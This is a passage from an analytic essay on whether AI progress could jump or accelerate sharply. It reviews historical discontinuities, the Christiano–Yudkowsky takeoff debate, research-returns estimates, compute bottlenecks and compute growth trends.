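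Some of the ten events resulted from a burst of unusual effort. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted to build it. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about 25 miles up, compared with a previous record of around one mile. AI Impacts suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but that nobody had wanted one enough to accept its poor accuracy and small payload.

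In other cases, a technology improved gradually until it crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they first did so in 1919, they flew at about four times the liners' average speed. Intercontinental missiles had an even sharper threshold, because an unpowered projectile must travel extremely fast to reach another continent. Someone who tracked rocket speeds alongside aircraft speeds could have predicted that jump, but a chart of the fastest existing way to deliver a weapon would have shown nothing unusual beforehand.

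The size of a jump also depends on which curve researchers extrapolate. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been following something close to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

Sparse data can also make a kink look like a jump. In the example of 600 and 800 units, progress might have sped up to 40 units a year just after the earlier reading, with no jump. This may partly explain why, of the 15 trends in the study that had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a discontinuity. AI Impacts describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, an overseer who sees a jump should also expect faster progress afterwards.

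The study's unit sets a very high bar for AI. At the current rate of 14 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would be 140 points on the ECI, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A two-year jump would not count, even though it could leave a safety team badly unprepared. The rarity of jumps equal to a century of progress is therefore little reassurance about the much smaller jumps that would matter for AI.

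### Whether advanced AI would be an exception

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews eleven arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would be unusually likely to bring a jump. It finds none convincing but leaves the question open.

One argument for a jump is that developers can copy software, so they could make millions of copies of the first AGI almost at once. AI Impacts replies that all software can be copied, and that a new program usually replaces many copies of a slightly worse one. Copying can therefore amplify a jump but not create it. Another argument is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm that someone will suddenly find. The reply is that people have invented many simple things before, and large jumps are still rare.

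A third argument is that a threshold in usefulness can cause a jump in performance without much of a jump in value for money. If a gun became a hundred times more valuable once its bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed. Bullets might suddenly get faster, but the guns would also cost far more, so value for money would hardly jump. Nuclear weapons fit this account. They were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but it isn't clear that they improved the cost-effectiveness of explosives.

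The intelligence explosion is also one of the eleven, although AI Impacts notes that a feedback loop that speeds up a little at each step isn't strictly a discontinuity. It replies that positive feedback is common and rarely goes fast or far enough to dominate, but that quantitative models could change its view. That caution seems right, since the historical record of jumps has little bearing on whether a loop will blow up.

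AI Impacts wrote the review before it finished the historical study, when it had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years' progress. It later found many more and concluded that discontinuities were more common than it had thought, though still not that common, so the review's description of the base rate as "extremely low" is out of date. This somewhat weakens the replies that rely on discontinuities being rare.

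### Christiano and Yudkowsky on thresholds

The best-known dispute about jumps in AI is between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of AI. They agree that sufficiently advanced AI will improve itself very quickly, but disagree about what happens before that.

Christiano expects a blowup without a jump or a kink. He calls AI "another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth we are currently experiencing", in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build a mediocre one, which will already speed up progress. Developers compete to make their systems useful, so they should find the intermediate versions and sell them.

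Yudkowsky accepts that there will be earlier versions of AGI but doubts that they will have much effect. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he points out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but none was simply a slower version of it. Chimpanzees share most of their biology with people but have far less than a tenth of the effect people have on the world. A nearly complete AGI might likewise do very little until developers added the missing part.

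Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by saying that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology, whereas AI companies work directly on usefulness. Yudkowsky replies that evolution still found a small change in design that brought a large gain in general ability, so AI researchers could stumble on one too. His scenario is therefore possible, but this argument doesn't make it likely.

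The historical data give Christiano some support. AI Impacts sorted its trends by how closely they tracked what people wanted from a technology. It found large discontinuities in 11 of 16 trends for single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six trends that roughly measured how well a product did its job. Six trends are too few to prove much. An overseer may also care about a single feature, such as skill at finding software flaws, which could jump even while overall usefulness rises smoothly.

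Yudkowsky also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows until something stops it. After 10,000 generations, the second reaction is about 22,000 times its original size and the first has almost vanished. A smooth change in one number thus produces completely different outcomes. Astral Codex Ten objects that AI improvements don't disappear as neutrons do, so any system that can keep improving itself is past the threshold in some sense.

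Time is another problem for the comparison. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second, but 10,000 monthly rounds of AI development would take more than 800 years. If AI development barely crossed such a threshold, progress would look no different for a long time. An abrupt change would need very short rounds, or a gain per round that soon rose well above the threshold.

Benchmarks provide a milder example of a hidden threshold. At a steady 14 ECI points a year, a model's expected score on ARC-AGI rises from 20% to 80% in about 11 months. Someone who knows the benchmark's difficulty can predict when this will happen, but nobody has a comparable difficulty rating for, say, designing a new weapon, and the ECI trend doesn't provide one. This is the most persuasive part of Yudkowsky's case, and it doesn't require any break in the trend.

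The two positions can also be closer than they sound. A comment on *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, describes a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and its output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, total output over six successive years is 1.01, 1.04, 1.11, 1.33, 2 and 4. Output first doubles within one year when it goes from 2 to 4, and it almost doubles over the four years before that. A little growth in human output would complete the earlier doubling, so the takeoff is only just slow by Christiano's definition. On a logarithmic chart, AI output is a straight line, but total output bends sharply upwards within a few years.

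The comment raises the estimated chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, with nearly all of it in cases close to this boundary. Much depends on whether people and AI produce more together than they would separately. If they do, the economy speeds up earlier and more gradually. Another participant thinks this effect is negligible because, by Amdahl's law, AI's contribution would stay small until AI could do almost all of the work.

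It is hard to find evidence that would separate the two views, because both predict steady growth up to a threshold. After long discussion, the two sides found only one question to bet on: whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by a set date. Yudkowsky thought this slightly more likely than the other side did, but the date of one win is weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

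### AlphaGo from inside and outside

Both sides also claim support from AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. After an earlier program won with a four-move head start, its designer, Rémi Coulom, predicted that machines would need about ten more years to beat the best players on equal terms. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Between the two matches, Jonathan Schaeffer, whose own program had solved draughts, told Scientific American that the gap to the top players had shrunk enormously but that the human was still more likely to win. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* called the rise "quite distinct" from that of chess machines. Chess programs had improved more regularly, and the largest departure from trend noted in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* is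 a four-year discontinuity in 2008.

In a discussion published as Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano tried to measure how surprising the jump in Go programs was. The programs had been gaining about one "stone", a unit of playing strength, each year. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion was roughly on trend, at four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012. Its successor AlphaZero was about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 level, which was 16 years of progress in about five at the old pace of 200 points a year. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, Christiano estimated that it was about ten years ahead of schedule, up from his estimate of five or six at the start of the conversation. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity as substantial if it is roughly ten years or more ahead of trend.

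Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen the stone scale in hindsight to make progress look smooth. Christiano answered that the trend came from a graph drawn in 2014, before AlphaGo. He attributes AlphaGo's lead to the fact that hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind did, and the difference in hardware supports this. Computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* lists 1,202 processors for AlphaGo in October 2015 and two-core laptops for the programs at an event in November 2014. AlphaGo's lead thus came partly from a one-off increase in inputs, which should be rarer in a field where companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

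Progress that looks sudden to the public may look gradual inside the laboratory. Irpan (2016) compares this kind of research to chipping at a thick wall for years, until one group breaks through and reporters describe only the final blow. Readers commenting on Astral Codex Ten similarly suggested that DeepMind's internal chart of AlphaGo's strength might have been continuous, while the public saw a few sudden victories. One commenter added that researchers had already published AlphaGo's main components, so outsiders could have known all the parts without knowing how strong the combination would be.

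Secrecy can turn a kink into a jump. Suppose the best public systems gain 10 points a year, and a laboratory that starts level with them gains 30 points a year in private. Its staff see a kink with a slope ratio of 3 at the start of the project. If the laboratory publishes after 18 months, the public record jumps 30 points in a day, which equals three years of progress at the earlier public rate. If it had published every three months, outsiders would have seen steps of 7.5 points and could have spotted the steeper slope within the first year.

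## Whether AI research feeds back strongly enough to blow up

Most estimates of how strongly AI feeds back into its own development concern algorithms. This loop could speed up sooner than the others because a better algorithm can run on existing computers, while new chips need factories. Better algorithms strengthen the loop by letting a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, but each further improvement takes more research to find, which weakens it.

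### Jones's equation with AI as the researcher

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of ideas that most of this work still uses:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI algorithms. L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The percentage growth rate of A is δ L^λ A^(−β), which falls as A rises if L stays the same. A fixed research staff therefore can't sustain even exponential growth.

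AI changes this because the amount of labour now depends on A. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, C. Doubling efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA in suitable units. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the power law with p = 1 + λ − β, so it blows up if research returns (λ/β) are above 1.

Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, but most papers that estimate research returns use it for the ratio λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ = β but generally differ otherwise. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. Every value of r below is the ratio.

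The ratio λ/β is also easier to measure than λ or β alone. If A and L both grow exponentially, the growth rate of A is constant, which requires λ times the growth rate of L to equal β times the growth rate of A. So λ/β is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. We can therefore estimate it from data on human researchers before automation happens, as long as AI labour would face the same difficulties as human labour.

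### Returns of 1.2 and 0.8

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimated that software efficiency doubles about every six months. It suggested that full automation could cut this to roughly a month or two. Suppose AI takes over all the research and the next doubling takes one month. If there is no duplicated work (λ = 1), each doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. The table gives the length of selected doublings in months.

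| Doubling | λ/β = 1.2 | λ/β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fourth | 0.71 | 1.68 |
| Seventh | 0.50 | 2.83 |
| Tenth | 0.35 | 4.76 |
| Sum of all doublings | 9.2 | infinite |

With returns of 1.2, efficiency blows up after 9.2 months. Duplicated work, which lowers λ, would delay the blowup but not prevent it. If λ were 0.5 and returns were still 1.2, the blowup would come after about 18 months.

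With returns of 0.8, efficiency doubles 6.8 times in the first year, three times in the second and twice in the third, which was the yearly pace before automation. Progress then falls below that pace. After three years, efficiency is about 60 times higher than on the old trend, a lead of roughly three years.

Early on, this burst is easy to mistake for a lasting kink. In the first three months, efficiency doubles 2.6 times with returns of 0.8 and 3.4 times with returns of 1.2, compared with half a doubling at the old pace. Both look like kinks with a slope ratio between five and seven. If an overseer assumed the new slope would last in the 0.8 case, they would expect 31 doublings in three years, but only 12 would happen.

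A burst of progress can be dangerous even if it fades. In Forethought's example, with returns of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, at a time when AI can already do all the research.

### How little data the estimates use

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the most careful estimates for software. It covers a chess engine, image recognition, reinforcement learning and two kinds of program that solve mathematical problems.

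| Area | Research returns | 90% range | Data on efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 255 measurements |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | One average growth rate |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | One average growth rate |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | One average growth rate |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | One average growth rate |

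The chess engine is Stockfish, whose developers test each proposed change and publish the results. Erdil and colleagues converted its rating gains into savings in computing time and measured research by the number of tests per day. Dividing the two growth rates, 55% by 23% a year, gives returns of 2.4, but fitting the whole equation to the daily data gives 0.83. Dividing the growth rates fails here because it works only once both series have settled into steady exponential growth.

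In each of the other four areas, Erdil and colleagues had a single growth rate, covering between four and 21 years, and measured research labour by counting people who published papers. With so little data, the estimates depend heavily on the starting assumptions and stay fairly close to the shortcut's. For computer vision, the estimate is 1.44, compared with 1.45 from the shortcut. The error seen in chess could be present here too, with no way to detect it. The only area with plenty of data is also the only one with a central estimate below 1, which is a reason to be suspicious of the higher figures.

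Later work has reused these numbers. Forethought's case for returns above 1 rests mainly on the computer vision estimate, plus an unpublished preliminary analysis suggesting that returns for language models are at least as high. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, also takes its default of 1.25 for software from Erdil and colleagues. Agreement among such models is weak evidence because they share a source.

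The newest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is based mainly on how much less computation it takes each year to run a language model that reaches a given score on graduate-level science questions. This is a better measure than training efficiency because the computation needed to run a model determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of computers can support. The data cover a short period and few models, so Tadepalli pools them with three estimates of training efficiency and finds that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, which puts research returns at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also lists an earlier estimate for language models, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, of 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21.

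*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates research returns at about 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. Epoch AI's range for yearly efficiency growth runs from twofold to fiftyfold, which would put returns anywhere from 0.6 to 3.6 if inputs triple. The central estimates slightly favour a blowup, but the measurements are far too rough to tell 1.2 from 0.8.

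### When people still do part of the research

Setting L = CA assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli drops this assumption and finds that a blowup still requires efficiency to improve fast enough, as described above. The share of research that only people can do also has to shrink fast enough, though it never has to reach zero. If that share shrinks too slowly, the remaining human work limits the pace of the whole project, as in Amdahl's law. If it shrinks quickly but efficiency doesn't improve, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks.

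Tadepalli estimates how fast the work left to people is shrinking by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of 96 METR tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. This gives "capability returns" of 3.45, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22, where anything above 1 is enough for a blowup. The central figure may be too high, because METR's tasks have answers that a program can check and much of AI research doesn't.

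Tadepalli then ran the model with 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, and in 37% only efficiency fell short. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of a blowup, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The growth rate of efficiency mattered more than all the other inputs together. None of the runs in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth blew up, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

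Cunningham and colleagues test whether today's loop, with people still in it, can already sustain its own acceleration. They calculate that this would require each additional ECI point to raise research effort by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, by spreading a self-reported fourfold labour uplift at Anthropic over a gain of 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop seems to be below the threshold. However, 9% is an average since early 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help, and the most recent points have probably added more than the earlier ones.

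Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a feedback loop can pass the threshold and then fall back below it. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. That part could improve faster and faster, but even if it eventually needed no computation, training would only become twice as efficient. They call such an episode a "growth spurt" and think spurts are likely, because AI will be better at some parts of the work than others.

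### Other loops, and limits on working in parallel

A software loop too weak to blow up on its own could still blow up when combined with other loops, as in Kendiukhov's example of AI and the economy. This can happen even if each loop has an exponent below 1. For example, software S might improve at a rate of S^0.8 H^0.3 and hardware H at a rate of H^0.8 S^0.3. If they start out equal, they stay equal, so each follows dA/dt = A^1.1 and blows up.

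*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies such links between fields of research, along with the extra research that a richer economy can pay for. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a blowup within six years. The simulation is calibrated to trends in AI progress, but nobody has yet observed links nearly that strong, so the six-year figure is best read as an illustration.

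Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on judgement rather than statistical estimation, that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The odds don't measure how fast each loop would run. The chip loops depend on building and equipping factories, so chip production is probably the slowest loop despite having the best odds.

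Research returns above 1 may also not be enough for a blowup. In Jones's equation, progress can be arbitrarily fast if L is large enough, because each additional researcher still adds something. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a robot factory as a counterexample. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence. Better tools for dividing up and coordinating work would raise this limit, but someone would have to invent those tools first.

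If those tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the blowup comes later. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once and progress continues at the new rate. That would be a true kink, and it could happen with returns of 1.2 or higher. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how quickly these tools improve, and suggests giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same research problem to see when extra agents stop helping.

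### Thorstad's doubts about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which its defenders haven't provided. Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, that physical limits eventually stop any rapid growth, and that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

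The main example of ideas getting harder to find is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold, so keeping up the pace took about 18 times as much research. Research returns can still be above 1 when productivity falls this much. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives returns of roughly 5 by the growth-rate shortcut. The shortcut can be badly wrong, as it was for chess, but here it would have to overstate returns by a factor of five for the true value to be as low as 1. Jones's equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find through β, and what matters is whether λ is larger than β.

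Other fields fit Thorstad's argument better. New drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Erdil and colleagues estimate returns of about 0.25 for the productivity of the whole US economy. They also found that the US data don't clearly show that more research speeds up productivity growth. This weakens the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but it doesn't support a blowup. If adding researchers doesn't speed up progress, λ is close to zero, and adding millions of AI researchers wouldn't speed it up either.

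Thorstad's claim about intelligence is weaker. He cites chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance, and invites critics to name a measure that grows exponentially. METR published one the following year, the time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Chess and Go ratings are also logarithmic, so a linear rise in rating is exponential growth in playing strength.

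Thorstad's best argument is against extrapolating far from limited evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small gains in design ability lead to large gains in the systems designed, citing the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still to be made. The estimates of research returns have the same weakness, because they come from a few years of progress over a limited range of capability. If returns are 1.2, a 20% rise in β would be enough to stop the acceleration.

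This is a strong reason to doubt that a blowup would continue through many orders of magnitude, but it is less reassuring about the first few months. If returns are 1.2 and the first doubling takes one month, efficiency grows 64-fold in less than five months, and β might not rise much in that time.

### More AI labour is not the same as more intelligence

When A stands for efficiency, a higher A means more copies of the same AI researcher, or faster ones. This leaves out differences in ability between researchers. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If a model counts only total labour, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Ord therefore says that a model with this kind of A describes an "efficiency explosion", not really an intelligence explosion.

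Ord also regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could try to raise intelligence as well as efficiency. But they might succeed more in some fields than in others, and performance on tasks that a program can't grade might level off even if efficiency blew up.

Cunningham and colleagues build this possibility into their equations by separating narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research, so they can accelerate while the broad ones hardly change. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term, but that it could spread, for instance if a narrow system discovered algorithms that learn from far fewer examples.

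Most benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to grade, so an index built from them could rise steeply even if progress sped up only on such tasks. Overseers might then wrongly conclude that every ability was improving as quickly. Judgments about whether a new model is safe are hard to grade, so AI might speed up the development of new models much more than the work of checking them.

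## Whether compute limits or breaks the curve

AI systems that do research need compute for experiments as well as to run on, because developers usually find out whether a new training method works by trying it. Most of the estimates of research returns assume that these systems need compute only to run on. The need for experiments can hold back a feedback loop that would otherwise blow up. Compute is also an input to training, so the curve can bend whenever growth in compute speeds up or slows down.

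### Labour and experiments

Economists use a standard formula for inputs that can partly replace each other. For AI research, it combines labour L and experiment compute E into research effort R:

R = [γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a developer can replace one input with the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising developer will use σ% more compute per researcher. At σ = 1, the formula becomes R = E^γ L^(1−γ).

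The table shows how many times research effort multiplies when labour grows and experiment compute doesn't, with γ = 0.5.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | unlimited |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | unlimited |

With ten times the labour, an elasticity of 0.83 gives almost the same result as an elasticity of 1, so early experience with AI researchers won't show whether a ceiling lies ahead.

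In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) replace labour in Jones's equation with this research effort and work out when AI researchers on a fixed stock of computers would cause a blowup. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies: research returns (λ/β) must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, research returns multiplied by labour's weight, (1 − γ)λ/β, must be above 1. With a weight of two thirds on compute, research returns would have to be above 3.

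If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so a blowup would require a negative β, meaning that each idea makes the next one easier to find. A constant team of human researchers would then be enough for a blowup, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

This ceiling limits research effort, not capability, so with fixed compute, progress continues but slows as ideas get harder to find. If compute grows exponentially, the ceiling rises with it, and efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of compute. Chip supply then sets the long-run pace, however many AI researchers there are.

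### Two answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would let a software-only blowup continue. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This happens when the cheaper input is a good substitute for the more expensive one.

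Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, because researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models, which keep growing. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, yet compute still took a growing share of spending, so companies probably can't do without it. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

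We can't tell from the data which definition is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The ratio's level is also disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

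The higher estimate is also fragile. It falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, and to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they use only data from 2020 onwards. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar to the main result, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

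Later work has mostly assumed an elasticity instead of measuring one. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill take σ = 1 as a baseline and estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. This cuts every estimate of research returns to a third, so their own figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63. Thomas Kwa of METR uses a rule proposed by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the speed of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the speed through labour alone then requires multiplying labour by about 3.5. Under this rule, a blowup requires research returns above 1.8, compared with 3 under Ho and Whitfill's weight on compute, although σ is 1 in both cases. The weight on compute can therefore matter as much as the elasticity.

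Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, for how well AI labour and human labour replace each other across research tasks. The value comes from models of economic growth. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so the 49% of simulation runs that met the conditions for a blowup don't account for any slowdown from limited compute.

Experiments inside companies could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or varying only the amount of AI labour, which would be cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the elasticity of substitution between them is low.

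### Whether smaller experiments are enough

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute limits AI progress less than economic data would suggest. Estimates from other parts of the economy imply elasticities of substitution between labour and capital of about 0.45 to 0.87. The estimate for US manufacturing is about 0.7, which would limit AI research to roughly six times its present speed even with unlimited AI labour. Forethought objects that such estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many powers of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

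A more specific argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute researchers need for each experiment. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. AI researchers could also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and extrapolate from small models to large ones.

An obvious objection is that only near-frontier experiments matter, and better algorithms don't make those more numerous because the largest models grow too. Forethought responds that over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed. Measurements of that progress are too rough to rule out some slowing, but this history makes an elasticity near zero hard to believe.

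Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would hardly slow the early stages of a feedback loop but could stop it later. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. Both estimates are judgements that Forethought calls very tentative.

Other evidence suggests that small experiments miss the most important discoveries. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances, ran some small tests, and reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Such advances can look unremarkable in a small test. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

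They illustrate the consequences with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by either T or algorithmic efficiency A, whichever is smaller. If T is 100 and A is 10, capability is 1,000. Raising A to 100 raises capability to 10,000, but further improvements in algorithms add nothing until compute grows. They also offer a less discouraging explanation, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because compute kept growing and they had little reason to look for others. AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers would have a reason to look for other methods.

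Small experiments can probably replace many large ones, but not all. That would fit an elasticity somewhat below 1, in which case the loop would speed up considerably before the shortage of experiments stopped it.

### How fast compute is growing

The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, according to a 2026 Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Kwa puts growth at threefold a year. OpenAI's annual spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year between late 2022 and 2025, by Ho and Whitfill's figures. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although data on models released since 2024 are scarce.

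Training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. If training compute grows fivefold a year and chip capacity grows 3.3-fold, a run that uses 5% of the world's AI chips today would need all of them in about seven years, unless runs also get longer. Training compute could then grow only as fast as capacity. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, this slowdown would cause a mild downward kink in effective compute, with a slope ratio of about 0.9. Single models can also depart from the trend. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that part of the lead of Anthropic's Mythos model may come from an unusually large training run, which the company couldn't keep repeating.

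AIs doing research also compete with experiments for chips. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. To grow that much, the share must have started below 1%, but it can't grow much further at this rate without displacing experiments or training. Rental prices also suggest a compute shortage. They had been falling by about 30% a year, but Todd found that they rose by 30% over four months in early 2026.

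The build-out depends heavily on investors. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. This left the build-out exposed in the autumn of 2026, when AI shares fell and financing tightened. Growth could probably continue through that autumn, because companies order chips and start building data centres well before they can use them. Tighter financing is more likely to slow growth in capacity from 2027 onward.

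Revenue could fill part of the gap. Todd calculates that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. High rental prices also make new data centres more profitable. But local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A slower build-out therefore seems more likely than a halt, though a long investment slump could change that.

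### A slower build-out and a hard ceiling

Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon, and additional compute for the rest. If compute's exponential growth rate halves while algorithms keep improving as before, the horizon's doubling time lengthens from 131 days to about 180, a downward kink with a slope ratio of 0.73. If compute stops growing, the doubling time becomes about 285 days, or between 185 and 420 days across Tadepalli's 31–71% range for the share due to algorithms.

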